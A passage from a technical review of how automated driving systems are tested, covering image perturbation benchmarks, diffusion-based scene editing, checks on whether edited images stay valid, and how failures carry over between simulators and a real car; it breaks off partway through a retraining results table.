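*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) compares far more kinds of image change than DeepTest or DeepRoad, and has a network drive on the changed images. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched a set of 2,943 papers in order of citations and date, stopped when ten in a row added nothing new, and found 38 types of perturbation in 20 sources.

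They dropped shearing, rotation and reflection because these can change the correct driving command or confuse even a human. They dropped two GAN and style-transfer methods because the output was unrealistic or unreliable. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds per image, and the faster simulator needs a new frame every 33 milliseconds. That left 32 types of perturbation. To set the strengths, they increased each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps.

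Lambertenghi and colleagues first tested SegFormer, a network that assigns every pixel to a class such as road or vehicle. They ran it offline on Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving images. The score for each class is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area that either covers. The second system was a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and throttle. They trained one model in the Udacity simulator and another in the simulator for Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car. Each model then drove ten roads at five strengths of each perturbation, or 50 runs per perturbation. Without perturbations, both models finished every road.

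The table below shows the average result for each category. The success rate for the category's worst type is in brackets.

| Category | Types | SegFormer overlap | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 5 | 0.50 | 87% (66%) | 99% (98%) |
| Blur | 4 | 0.60 | 91% (84%) | 96% (94%) |
| Weather and light | 5 | 0.63 | 67% (30%) | 86% (52%) |
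| Distortion | 4 | 0.58 | 77% (54%) | 96% (90%) |
| Shift and scale | 2 | – | 45% (20%) | 55% (46%) |
| Patterns drawn on the image | 5 | 0.65 | 84% (58%) | 82% (66%) |
| Colour and tone | 7 | 0.61 | 62% (24%) | 75% (46%) |

Noise was the worst category for SegFormer and nearly harmless for the driving networks. At the highest strength, impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) cut SegFormer's overlap to 0.21, but across all strengths DAVE-2 still finished 96% of its Udacity runs and all of its Donkey Car runs. Snow barely affected SegFormer, but DAVE-2 finished only 30% of its Udacity runs in snow. This contrast shows that a list of the most harmful perturbations for one system is of little use for another. It does not show what offline testing of DAVE-2 would have missed, because SegFormer is a different network with a different task.

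The results also differed between the two simulators. With snow added, 96% of Donkey Car runs succeeded. With changed contrast, 90% of runs succeeded in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. With swapped or inverted colours, 24% succeeded in Udacity and 82% in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' different car physics. That may be part of the explanation, but each simulator also had its own trained network and image style, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

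The car also drove less steadily in the runs that succeeded. Jitter, which measures how quickly the car's position in the lane changes, was 2.8% in Udacity without perturbations and 45% with Gaussian noise, although 86% of the runs with noise counted as successes. Every perturbation raised the average jitter in both simulators, at least among the runs that finished.

Each run had a limit of 200 seconds, about twice the normal time. With increased colour saturation, the Donkey Car network failed 27 of 50 runs, all by exceeding this limit rather than by leaving the road. A test that compares only steering angles could not have found these failures.

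The shift and scale results deserve less weight than the table suggests. Shifting every frame by the same amount is like misaligning the camera, and a human driving from that picture alone would also end up to one side of the lane. Lambertenghi and colleagues removed rotation and shearing for a similar reason but kept shifts, which caused the most failures of any image change in Udacity.

They then tested whether training on these artificial changes helps in simulated weather. After one more training pass over perturbed images from a new scene, SegFormer's overlap rose from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain, from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog, and from 0.66 to 0.72 in normal conditions. DAVE-2 drove two new roads in Udacity with perturbed images while a conventional controller with access to the road layout recorded the correct commands. After one extra training pass over this data, DAVE-2 had the following success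 rates on a separate set of test roads.

| Conditions in Udacity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64% | 78% |
| Dawn | 57% | 64% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% |
| Moonshine | 21% | 78% |
| Starry night | 21% | 78% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% |
| Dark and overcast | 5% (probably 50%) | 85% |

The 5% is almost certainly an error. The team describes 15 test roads, but all the other percentages fit 14, and the seven failures they report for dark and overcast conditions leave seven successes out of 14, or 50%. The gain there would then be about 36 points, not 80. The largest gains are in moonshine and starry night, at 57 points each.

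These are large improvements for one short round of training, but the perturbations may not account for all of them. The extra training also showed the networks new roads and scenes, and both networks got better in normal conditions. Fine-tuning a second copy on the same roads with unaltered images would show how much the perturbations add. The 32 perturbations also included fog and snow filters, so the weather was already partly familiar. The retrained DAVE-2 drove less smoothly, with jitter in normal conditions rising from 2.3% to 5.2%.

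## Synthetic weather and scenery, and checking that the meaning is preserved

DeepRoad had to train a new network on snowy photographs before it could make a sunny road look snowy. A diffusion model pretrained on a large set of images can make this kind of change without further training. A tester gives it a driving image and a phrase such as "change season to autumn" and gets an edited image back in a second or two. However, the model may also change things the tester wanted to keep.

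### How a diffusion model edits a driving image

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, compare three ways of controlling the edit.

An instruction-editing model redraws the whole image to follow a written instruction. One setting controls how closely it follows the text, and another controls how much of the original image it keeps. The road changes shape if the text setting is too high, and the edit hardly shows if the image setting is too high. The road is not protected from editing, so the model can widen it, bend it or add a junction.

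Inpainting keeps some pixels and repaints the rest. The simulator labels exactly which pixels are road, and keeping those pixels means the road's shape, position and markings cannot change, but everything else can. On an empty road this does little harm. In a town, the model would paint over pedestrians, cars and traffic lights unless the tester protects those pixels too. The road also keeps its old lighting, so a night scene can contain a road in full daylight.

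Inpainting with refinement tries to fix that mismatch. It adds some noise to the whole inpainted image and then removes it, which blends the road into its new surroundings. To keep the road in place, a ControlNet (a side network attached to a frozen diffusion model) guides the model with a map of the edges in the original image. Adding more noise allows larger changes to the image but preserves the road less accurately. A worn, low-contrast lane line may be missing from the edge map, and the model could then remove it.

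Other tools replace the edge map with a segmentation map, the kind SegFormer produces. *AtteConDA* (2026) describes several, including DGInStyle, which generates a new image to fit a given map so that the map can serve as the image's label. However, a map with a single class for road does not show where the lane lines are, so the model may draw them in the wrong place.

In video, successive frames must also stay consistent. *HorizonComposer* (Soroco, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that general video editors often corrupt lanes and vehicles when they change the weather or time of day. *LangDriveCTRL* (He, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2025) found that Cosmos, a model that edits video directly, could alter the scene's structure or insert unrequested objects. The paper's own tool inserts vehicles and then uses a diffusion model to make them look real. In one example, a strong setting produced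 a realistic taxi but removed its roof light.

### Putting the edits in front of a driving system

Most earlier work on generated driving images used model-level tests. Baresi and colleagues edited the images inside the Udacity simulator while the car was driving. At each step, a network redraws the camera image, the system under test steers from the redrawn image, and the simulator moves the car along the original road. The lane's position is still available from the simulator, so the test needs no label for the new image.

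The diffusion models were too slow for this, at 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per image, and they can draw the same scenery differently in each frame. The team therefore generated 2,000 edited images for each condition and trained a CycleGAN, a type of GAN that converts images from one style to another, to imitate them. The CycleGAN took 12 milliseconds per image, which lengthened a test run from 15.7 to 16.0 minutes.

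The team listed 52 conditions, covering weather, seasons, times of day and places. They left out snow and rain because these reduce grip, but kept "winter", although an image model prompted for winter may well draw snow. To choose nine conditions for the experiment, they used a variational autoencoder trained on the driving systems' training images and measured its error in reconstructing the edited images. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were the most familiar (lowest error). Autumn, desert and winter were in between, and dust storm, forest and night were the least familiar.

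The program automatically checks for distorted roads. It uses a segmentation network to mark the road pixels in the original and edited images, and discards the edit if the similarity of the two road areas is below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. This check rejected about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, under 1% from inpainting and 12% from inpainting with refinement.

To see whether people agreed with the check, the team showed participants 108 pairs of images and asked whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. Half of the pairs had passed the check and half had failed. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs.

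| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report that the check wrongly accepted 3% of the 87 image pairs. For a tester, the more useful figure is the share of accepted images that were wrong, which is 3 of 51, or 6%. The check also rejected 16 of the 64 edits that people thought were fine, which wastes computing time but does not create false failures.

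Both the check and the questionnaire covered the shape of the road but not its markings. An edit that moved the centre line by half a metre would leave the road area unchanged and could pass both. The team also set the 0.9 threshold using images of straight roads, left bends and right bends, so the check is better suited to catching a bend in the wrong direction than one that has become sharper.

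Four lane-keeping systems drove under each of the nine conditions: DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer network based on a vision transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another. With three editing methods, this gave 108 runs. The table shows the total number of lane departures and collisions.

| Editing method | Familiar conditions | In between | Unfamiliar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
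| Instruction-editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |
| All | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

The simulator's built-in conditions, which include night, rain, snow and fog, produced 31 failures. Baresi and colleagues conclude that their method found 20 times as many, but they do not say how many runs produced the 31. If each system drove under five built-in conditions, for example, the 20 runs would average about 1.6 failures each, against 5.6 with edited images, which is between three and four times as many. Failures with edited images were also more widespread, affecting up to 87.5% of the track's 40 sectors, against at most 17.5% with the built-in conditions.

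More than two thirds of the 600 failures come from instruction-editing, which people rated the least realistic of the three methods. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may mislead the driving systems, and note that these images also differ more from the training data. The 189 failures from the two inpainting methods are better evidence of faults that could occur on a road.

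The 69 failures in familiar conditions are also puzzling, since a sunny afternoon should be easy for these networks. The redrawing itself may have caused some of them. The team could test this by training a CycleGAN to reproduce the simulator's images unchanged and counting the failures it causes. This matters because the participants rated images from the diffusion models, while the cars drove on the CycleGAN's imitations. The method also applies the road check to the imitations, but nobody rated them.

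After up to 50 more rounds of training on a mixture of original and edited images, the systems failed 35% less often on average under the simulator's own conditions, and up to 82% less often in fog. This suggests that some of the weaknesses also matter outside the edited images, unless the extra training alone explains the gain.

The team also tried the method in CARLA on InterFuser, which uses three cameras and a laser scanner. For this test, they protected pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights as well as the road. InterFuser committed no infractions on the original images, but it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles on the edited ones. The check compares the positions of traffic lights but not their colours, and the CycleGAN redraws the whole frame, so a developer would need to check that the lights were still visibly red before counting the 25 cases as faults.

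### What a failure on an edited image proves

All these tests rely on a short argument:

1. The edit leaves the correct action the same.
2. The edited image is one that a car could meet.
3. Therefore, if the system handled the original correctly and gets the edited image wrong, it has a fault worth fixing.

Studies of image classifiers show how often the premises can fail. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) ran five test generators on handwritten digits and on photographs of house numbers and everyday objects. The study asked 220 people what the generated images showed, with two people per image. It counts an image as valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. A valid image need not be realistic, since a person can recognise a dog in a heavily altered photograph.

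The house-number tests show that changing an image can also change the correct answer. Every test began as a 5, and the generators reported a failure when the classifier read something else. Among the images that people accepted as house numbers, only 38% on average still showed a 5. For the generator Sinvad, people accepted 90% of the images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit. Most of its reported failures were therefore images in which the digit had changed, and the classifier may have read many of them correctly. The equivalent in driving would be an edit that turns a straight road into a left bend, so that a system is reported as failing when it correctly steers left.

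It is also hard to check by program whether an image makes sense. Riccio and Tonella tested two automatic validators, both of which use a variational autoencoder and reject images that it rebuilds badly. The validators agreed with people on 78% of the images, the same share as for Baresi and colleagues' road check (68 of 87 pairs). They made mistakes in both directions:

- They accepted all of Sinvad's everyday objects, of which people accepted only 60%. The autoencoder had learned small textures so well that it could rebuild a meaningless patchwork of them.
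- They rejected almost all of the house numbers from DeepJanus, which draws them in black and white. People recognised 61% of these as house numbers.

A validator that rejects images with high reconstruction error would be a poor filter for driving tests. Baresi and colleagues use that error to find unfamiliar conditions, which are the ones most worth testing, so the validator might remove images of dust storms first. But keeping invalid images can inflate coverage scores, as Dola (2021) showed in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, and so make a generator look more thorough than it is. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of image similarity and uses human feedback to improve the classifier that separates valid from invalid images.

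### Deciding in advance what may change

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, make the premise about the correct action explicit by starting from a written requirement. One example is that if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the car must not accelerate. The tester then lists features that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's colour or the background, and an image-editing model changes one feature at a time. The rule is:

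[φ(x) → ψ(N(x))] → [φ(x′) → ψ(N(x′))]

Here x is the original image, x′ is the edited one, N is the network, φ is the condition in the requirement and ψ is the required behaviour. If the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet the requirement on the edited one. If an edit makes the condition false, for example by removing the vehicle in front, the network's output on that image cannot count as a failure.

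For each requirement, the team edited 100 images ten times per feature. The network under test predicts acceleration and steering and was trained on CARLA images. When only the colour of the vehicle in front changed, the network broke the requirement in 39.7% of tests with green vehicles and 11.3% with blue ones. When the vehicle was changed to a truck, the figure was 10.5%. Developers can use these results to decide which features to add to the training data, and the failures are hard to dispute because a car should not accelerate towards a vehicle just because it is green.

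The background results are harder to interpret. One requirement is that a car in the leftmost lane, away from any intersection, must not steer left. After broad changes to the background, the network met this requirement in only 9.7% of tests. The SeFaR algorithm assumes that the edits preserve the condition, here the car's position, and records failures without checking. Mozumder and colleagues checked separately, using classifiers trained to recognise each condition, and found that the conditions held in 93.4% of images on average and in about 90% for this kind of case. Edits that broke the condition can therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

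But the classifiers check only what the requirement mentions. If an edit bends the road to the left, the car is still in the leftmost lane and away from an intersection, so the image passes the check even though steering left is now correct. Mozumder and colleagues inspected a sample for a different requirement by hand and found the road structure unchanged, which makes changed road structure less likely as a general explanation. Another possibility is that the network, which was trained only on CARLA's graphics, reacts to the style of the redrawn backgrounds. That would be a weakness, but it might not affect driving where the network is meant to be used.

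Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, let the system's output steer the image. Their tool, HyNeA, generates a street scene in which an object detector finds, say, a car. It attaches a small trainable network to the frozen diffusion model and adjusts it step by step until the detector no longer reports the car. The score it minimises has two parts:

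L = (pixel distance from the first image) + (distance of the detector's output from the chosen failure)

HyNeA searches efficiently by following gradients. On driving scenes it needed about six detector evaluations per test, compared with 232 for GIFTbench, an earlier method that changes images by adding random noise inside the model. HyNeA changed all the detections it targeted, compared with 72% for GIFTbench.

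The score does not require the car to remain visible. If a distant car covers 1% of the picture, the model can erase it without changing the rest, and the pixel distance stays small. The detector would then be right to report nothing. Weissl and colleagues asked people whether the object was still there only for ImageNet photographs of things like pizzas and sharks. People judged that 79% of HyNeA's images kept the original label, compared with 46% for GIFTbench. For driving scenes, they relied on automatic measures of image similarity and on examples. The tests are also model-level.

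### Taking the road from a recorded drive

A third group of tools edits a recorded drive and tries to keep its road layout, so that the old labels still apply. HorizonComposer edits driving videos using a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the scene. Soroco and colleagues froze the part of the model that follows this map, so that training could not make it follow the scene's layout less closely. The depth map helps preserve kerbs, buildings and the shapes of vehicles, but it can't distinguish a painted line from the asphalt around it, because both are at the same depth. The training therefore also uses a reward map that gives low scores to pixels where the edit has damaged lane lines, crosswalks or vehicles.

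Adding the edited videos to training data improved the detection of road lines by 5% and of objects by 7%. *HorizonWeaver* (2026), which edits single images, reports a 33% improvement for a network that draws a map of the car's surroundings. These gains are evidence that the labels usually remain correct after editing. However, wrong labels matter more in testing, because each one can cause a false failure, while a network can still learn from data with a few of them.

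*AutoWeather4D* (2026) changes the weather in 120 recorded scenes and scores how well each edit preserves the content. The score penalises invented objects but not snow cover or wet reflections, which real weather produces. That is sensible for judging realism, but snow that hides the lane markings matters to a lane-keeping system. *GA-Drive* (2026) separates a scene's geometry from its appearance, so a tester can edit the recorded frames once and then view the scene from new positions. Every new view takes its colours from the edited frames, which keeps the views consistent but also copies any mistake into all of them.

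*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the assumption that a car could encounter the test image. It rebuilds a recorded drive as a CARLA scenario without inventing new weather, taking the road layout from OpenStreetMap and the positions of parked cars from the recording. It then replaces CARLA's graphics with Gaussian Splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs in three dimensions, fitted to the recorded camera images. The system under test drives the car using these rendered images.

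The team tested it on a 450-metre residential street in Munich, where a modified Volkswagen had driven at 20 km/h, steered by a version of DAVE-2. They compared the rebuilt scene with the recording using the overlap measure from the perturbation benchmark. The overlap was 0.85 for the road but only 0.58 for cars. They then ran the network three times in each setting.

| | Real street | Rebuilt scene, Gaussian Splatting | Rebuilt scene, CARLA graphics |
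|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |

With CARLA's graphics, the car left the road twice and crashed once on a street that the same network had driven without failing. These were false failures caused by images the car would never see. The difference is large and consistent, though it comes from only three runs on one street.

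The agreement in the middle column is looser than the pass rates suggest. In the Gaussian Splatting runs, the network reached the end of the street, but 67% of the car's positions lay outside the corridor that the team used for comparison with the real drives, by about half a metre on average. The tool also does not yet rebuild moving traffic or pedestrians, so nothing else on the street moves during a test.

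Cam2Sim also relies on the images staying good when the car strays from the recorded route. He and colleagues note that the quality of Gaussian Splatting drops quickly as the viewpoint moves away from the original. A car about to leave its lane is moving away from the recorded path, so the images may be least reliable just when they determine whether the car fails.

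## Whether failures recur in another simulator or on a real car

Cam2Sim's network failed three times in CARLA's graphics on a street that it had driven safely in Munich. Most of the failures in earlier comparisons also happened in a single simulator, so they too may not recur elsewhere. A developer who finds a failing road needs to know whether the car would fail there again, and whether it would fail in another simulator or on a real road. If the failure is a wrong steering angle on an altered image, the developer also needs to know whether the car would leave the road, because one wrong angle does not always cause that.

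### Running the same test twice

Some tests are flaky, meaning they can give different verdicts when rerun in the same simulator. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, between 1% and 5% of simulated road tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and the team discarded them. Flakiness may be more common in richer simulations. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, partly because of simulator bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also attributes flakiness to physics calculations and to concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run.

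Discarding flaky tests makes a dataset easier to use, but it also hides faults such as a car leaving its lane on one run in five. Running each road several times and reporting the share of runs that fail keeps these faults in the results.

The score can also vary while the verdict stays the same. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* tested three driving networks ten times on each of 16 roads in three simulators. The cars never failed, but their distance from the lane centre varied between runs, by less than 0.7 metres. The failure limit was 2.2 metres, so a car that usually drifts 1.9 metres could pass on one run and fail on the next.

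### A model car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues made an early comparison between a simulator and a physical car. They used a one-sixteenth-scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre indoor track and built a digital twin, a simulation that copies the car and its surroundings. Three networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each drove in both settings. The team trained a separate copy of each network on 30 laps of manual driving in each setting, so the weights changed along with the environment.

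In normal conditions, the simulated and physical cars had nearly the same distribution of steering angles, but their positions on the track differed significantly, so comparing steering angles alone would have made the simulator seem faithful. The physical car drove less smoothly, with sharper corrections. Stocco and colleagues suggest noisier images and the delay before the steering responds as possible causes.

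The team then altered the live camera images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths. They tested three networks, which gave 285 settings, and ran one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track for each setting. They scored each lap from 0 to 15, depending on whether the car left the track, whether it got back, and how early in the lap this happened. The scores were the same in 165 settings (58%), worse on the physical car in 76 (27%) and worse in the simulator in 44 (15%).

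Requiring equal scores is a strict standard, because two cars that leave the track for good at different bends count as a mismatch. But pass/fail results also differed. In 25 (29%) of the 86 settings where a network passed in the simulator, it failed on the physical car. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, since each setting had only one lap per environment.

However, adversarial patterns, which the team computed to push the steering to one side, did more harm in simulation than on the physical car. The physical car did better in 16 of 36 settings and never did worse. Stocco and colleagues think clean computer-generated images are easier to manipulate than noisy real ones.

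They also tested a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the track. The network processes each image several times with random units switched off, and the spread of its outputs measures its uncertainty. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have taken 42 physical runs instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures. The team reports that this missed just 5%, which is 4 of all 86 settings, but those 4 are 16% of the failures.

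### Asking two simulators

Few testers have a digital twin of the car they are testing. *Two is Better Than One* proposes combining two general-purpose simulators, called digital siblings, to predict the results of testing on a twin. The siblings are BeamNG and Udacity, and the Donkey Car simulator serves as the twin. A single network, trained on images from all three simulators, drives in each, so differences in the results can't come from using separately trained networks.

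The team ran the road generator DeepHyperion in each of the two simulators, then drove the resulting roads in the other one. They grouped the roads by number of turns and sharpest curvature, and calculated the share of each group that failed in each simulator. The combined prediction for a group is the product of its two shares, so it is zero if half the roads fail in one simulator and none fail in the other.

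For DAVE-2 driving on ordinary simulator images, the correlation with failures in the twin was 0.65 for BeamNG, 0.58 for Udacity and 0.71 for the product. When a CycleGAN made the images look like photographs, the three values fell to 0.39, 0.38 and 0.46. Across three networks and both kinds of image, the product had the highest correlation in four of six cases and did worse than either simulator alone in one. It never beat the better simulator by more than about 0.07, so its main benefit is that testers avoid unknowingly picking the worse simulator.

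The target was itself a simulator, the digital twin of the physical Donkey Car. The physical car had already failed on many settings that the twin passed, so predicting the twin's behavior well is only indirect evidence about a real car. This evidence is easy to overstate because researchers use words such as "fidelity", "realism" and "validity" inconsistently, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026).

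### Searching for roads that fail everywhere

Digital siblings compare verdicts only after each search has finished, so a search may spend hours refining roads that fail in only one simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents MultiSim, which drives every candidate road in two simulators during the search. Each road gets four scores: the car's largest distance from the lane centre in each simulator, the difference between those distances, and how different the road is from earlier ones. As in AmbieGen, the search ranks roads by dominance. Suppose the car drifts 2.5 and 2.4 metres on one road, and 3.0 and 1.0 metres on another. The first road fails in both simulators, and its two distances differ by 0.1 metres rather than 2.0, so it does better on the third score.

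The team tested the driving networks DAVE-2, ViT (a vision transformer) and TCP (which also receives the planned path) on every pair of simulators from BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car. After each search in one simulator, they picked up to three failing roads from each failing cell of a feature map and drove each road five times in the other simulator. They confirmed a failure only if the car failed all five times.

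On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed in other simulators, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. The comparison disadvantages the single-simulator search because its roads had to fail five times in each of two other simulators. A road that makes the car fail on 90% of runs in every simulator has a 59% chance of failing five times out of five and a 35% chance of failing ten out of ten.

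The averages also hide large differences between pairs of simulators. With BeamNG and Donkey Car, the team confirmed 99% of failures for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, they confirmed 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. The team used Udacity to check the failures from BeamNG and Donkey Car, and noticed that its car steers less sharply than the cars in the other two. Such a car will often fail on sharp bends, which may explain part of the 99%.

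For DAVE-2, MultiSim mainly filtered out failures that could not be confirmed. Its best pair of simulators produced 23 confirmed failures per run, with a standard deviation of 13, which was not significantly more than searching in one simulator. It also took longer to reach the first confirmed failure, using 40% of the search time compared with 22% to 26% for single-simulator search. For TCP, the BeamNG and Udacity pair found more confirmed failures than single-simulator search and reached the first one sooner. A tester who searches in one simulator could get much of the benefit by re-running the failures in a second, and the team recommends at least this check.

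A learned filter can skip roads on which the simulators will probably disagree. The filter is a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, trained on the results of earlier searches. It raised the number of confirmed failures by 38% on average, but nearly all of that average increase came from TCP, where confirmed failures doubled from 4.1 to 8.3 per run. They rose only from 23.0 to 25.3 for DAVE-2 and from 15.5 to 15.8 for ViT.

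The predicted disagreements lay between the passing and failing regions of the feature map. This makes sense because a small difference in physics or timing is enough to change the verdict on a borderline road. DeepJanus searches for borderline pairs, so its roads may be among the least likely to give the same verdict elsewhere.

A failure that all three simulators agree on is still a false rejection if few real cars could follow the road. The team's example of a road with conflicting verdicts has a bend with a curvature of 0.24, a radius of about 4 metres, and most cars need a turning radius of at least 5 metres. The networks had already handled curvatures up to 0.19 in all three simulators, so many of the confirmed failures may involve bends like this one.

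### OpenCat: 32,580 roads driven again

In *OpenCat*, Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2025) measured how far pass/fail verdicts carry over when both the simulator and the driving program change. They converted all the roads in SensoDat, the dataset behind the recent test-selection contests, into a format that the Udacity simulator can use, and had DAVE-2 drive them. DAVE-2 passed on 98% of the roads, whereas the original drives in BeamNG had passed on 61%.

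Ali and colleagues do not report how many individual roads had the same result in both sets of drives. The original drives produced 12,654 failures and the new ones 545, so even if all 545 were on roads that had failed before, at least about 96% of the original failures disappeared.

Both the simulator and the driver changed, so the experiment cannot show which caused this. Speed is a plausible reason. In the digital-siblings study, whose framework OpenCat builds on, the car drove at no more than 30 km/h, slow enough for its tyres to grip on bends that BeamNG.AI often enters too fast. Roads that expose this weakness may be of little use for testing a slower car that steers from images.

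The results also differed between computers, although the team describes them as similar. The team ran some groups of roads on a Mac and others on a Windows machine. Among the roads from the generator Frenetic, 0.9% failed on the Mac and 5.8% on Windows. The groups had similar pass rates in the original data, so road difficulty is unlikely to explain a sixfold gap. The hardware may have changed the timing between the simulator and the network. Running the same roads on both machines would show whether the computer caused the gap.

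### Altered sensor data on a full-size car

Tests with altered images also leave open whether a wrong prediction would lead to a failed drive. Testers can check this in several ways. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares simulation alone, two mixtures of simulation and a physical vehicle, and fully physical testing on a small car. It separates differences in how the vehicle moves, what its sensors perceive and how it behaves overall.

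Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a full-size Volkswagen Passat on a public street. A program altered the sensor data while the car was driving, so only the perturbation was artificial. The street is 450 metres long, with three curves, no lane markings, and parked cars that partly block the lane. The car drove at 20 km/h.

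The tests covered two systems. One was a version of DAVE-2 that steered from camera images. The other was Autoware Mini, which groups LiDAR points into objects and plans a path around them. LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses.

The study covers 72 perturbations, 41 for the camera and 31 for LiDAR. The paper's results mention 42 camera perturbations in several places, but 41 must be correct. The paper lists 41, and 41 camera perturbations at five strengths plus 31 LiDAR perturbations at three strengths gives the 298 offline tests the team reports.

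The more than 740 runs include those 298 offline tests and another 298 that measured how fast each perturbation ran on the car's computers. Only 119 runs were drives with altered sensor data, and 30 more tested a retrained network. The speed tests ruled out five camera perturbations that took longer than the 33 milliseconds between images. Fog took 288 milliseconds and rain took 40, so the drives included neither of the two weather effects that DeepTest imitated.

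For the offline camera test, Lambertenghi and colleagues took a 128-second recording and compared the network's steering on altered images with its steering on the originals. They measured squared error with the steering-wheel angle in radians, so an error of 1.0 corresponds to a typical difference of about a sixth of a turn. Only 8 of the 41 perturbations had an average error above 1.0. For the drives, they started at the highest perturbation strength and reduced it after each failure.

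| Camera perturbation | Average squared error offline | Highest strength completed (of 5) | Result at strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 1 | Steering too erratic to start |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2 | Steered too little, about halfway |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 5 | Completed |
| Histogram equalisation (spreads out brightness levels) | 0.65 | 5 | Completed |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | 2 | Steered too much |
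| Glass blur | 0.23 | 2 | Steered too much |
| High-pass filter (keeps mainly edges and fine detail) | 0.10 | 4 | Collision after 96% of the route |

The high-pass filter is the most striking case but weak evidence by itself. Its offline error was nearly the same at every strength, and the car completed the route at strength 4. A single collision near the end could be chance. Glass blur and JPEG compression are better examples, because the car failed at three strengths of each.

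A large offline error was still a reliable warning of failure, though the car could also fail when the error was small. Six of the eight perturbations with an average error above 1.0 ran fast enough to use on the road, and all six made the car fail at several strengths. Of the other 30, about nine caused a failure at some strength.

The rank correlation between offline error and driving failure was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Lambertenghi and colleagues also found no overlap between the five worst camera settings on each measure, but this means less than it seems to because each setting seems to have had only one drive. Its failure rate can therefore only be 0 or 1, and more than 30 settings tie for worst.

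### Why the error and the drive come apart

The average error doesn't show when the errors happen. The recording has 3,840 images, taken at 30 per second. If the network's steering were off by half a turn for one second and perfect otherwise, the average squared error would be only 30 × 3.14² / 3,840, or about 0.08. The car might recover from this on an empty straight road, but it might not next to a parked car. The failures on the street clustered at the start, in the turns and near the end of the route.

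Squaring the error also removes its direction. If the steering is always 0.3 radians too far to the left, the car drifts steadily off its path. If an error of the same size switches between left and right on every image, the car barely leaves its path. The average squared error is 0.09 in both cases.

When the network is driving, it can also steer back after a mistake, which may be how the car completed the route with raindrops in the image despite large offline errors. A network that hardly responds to an altered image can have a small offline error on a mostly straight street, but it cannot correct a drift.

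The link between lost detections and failed drives was even weaker for LiDAR, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The offline measure was the share of objects detected in the original data that the system still detected after the change. Randomly deleting points reduced this share to 74% on average, yet the car completed the route at the highest strength. Adding scattered noise points left the share at 96%, but the car failed at all three strengths.

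Brief gaps in detection can explain some of this. Lambertenghi and colleagues saw parked vehicles disappear and reappear between scans, which gave the path planner unstable input. At five scans per second and 20 km/h, the car moves 1.1 metres between scans. A system that misses a parked car in 3% of 640 scans misses it about 19 times. Those misses might do no harm if they were spread over the recording, but in a row they would leave the obstacle undetected for nearly 4 seconds, or 21 metres of travel.

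The measure also leaves out objects that the altered data adds. Noise points could form a false obstacle that the planner tries to avoid, even if every real obstacle is still detected. The number of false detections and the longest run of scans with a missed detection would probably predict driving results better than the average detection rate.

### Retraining for real rain and glare

The team then retrained the camera network on the original training images plus one altered copy of each, with a random perturbation and strength. The original and retrained networks both drove the full route three times in each of five real conditions, without artificial changes to the images.

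| Real condition | Original network: routes completed | Retrained network: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet ground | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
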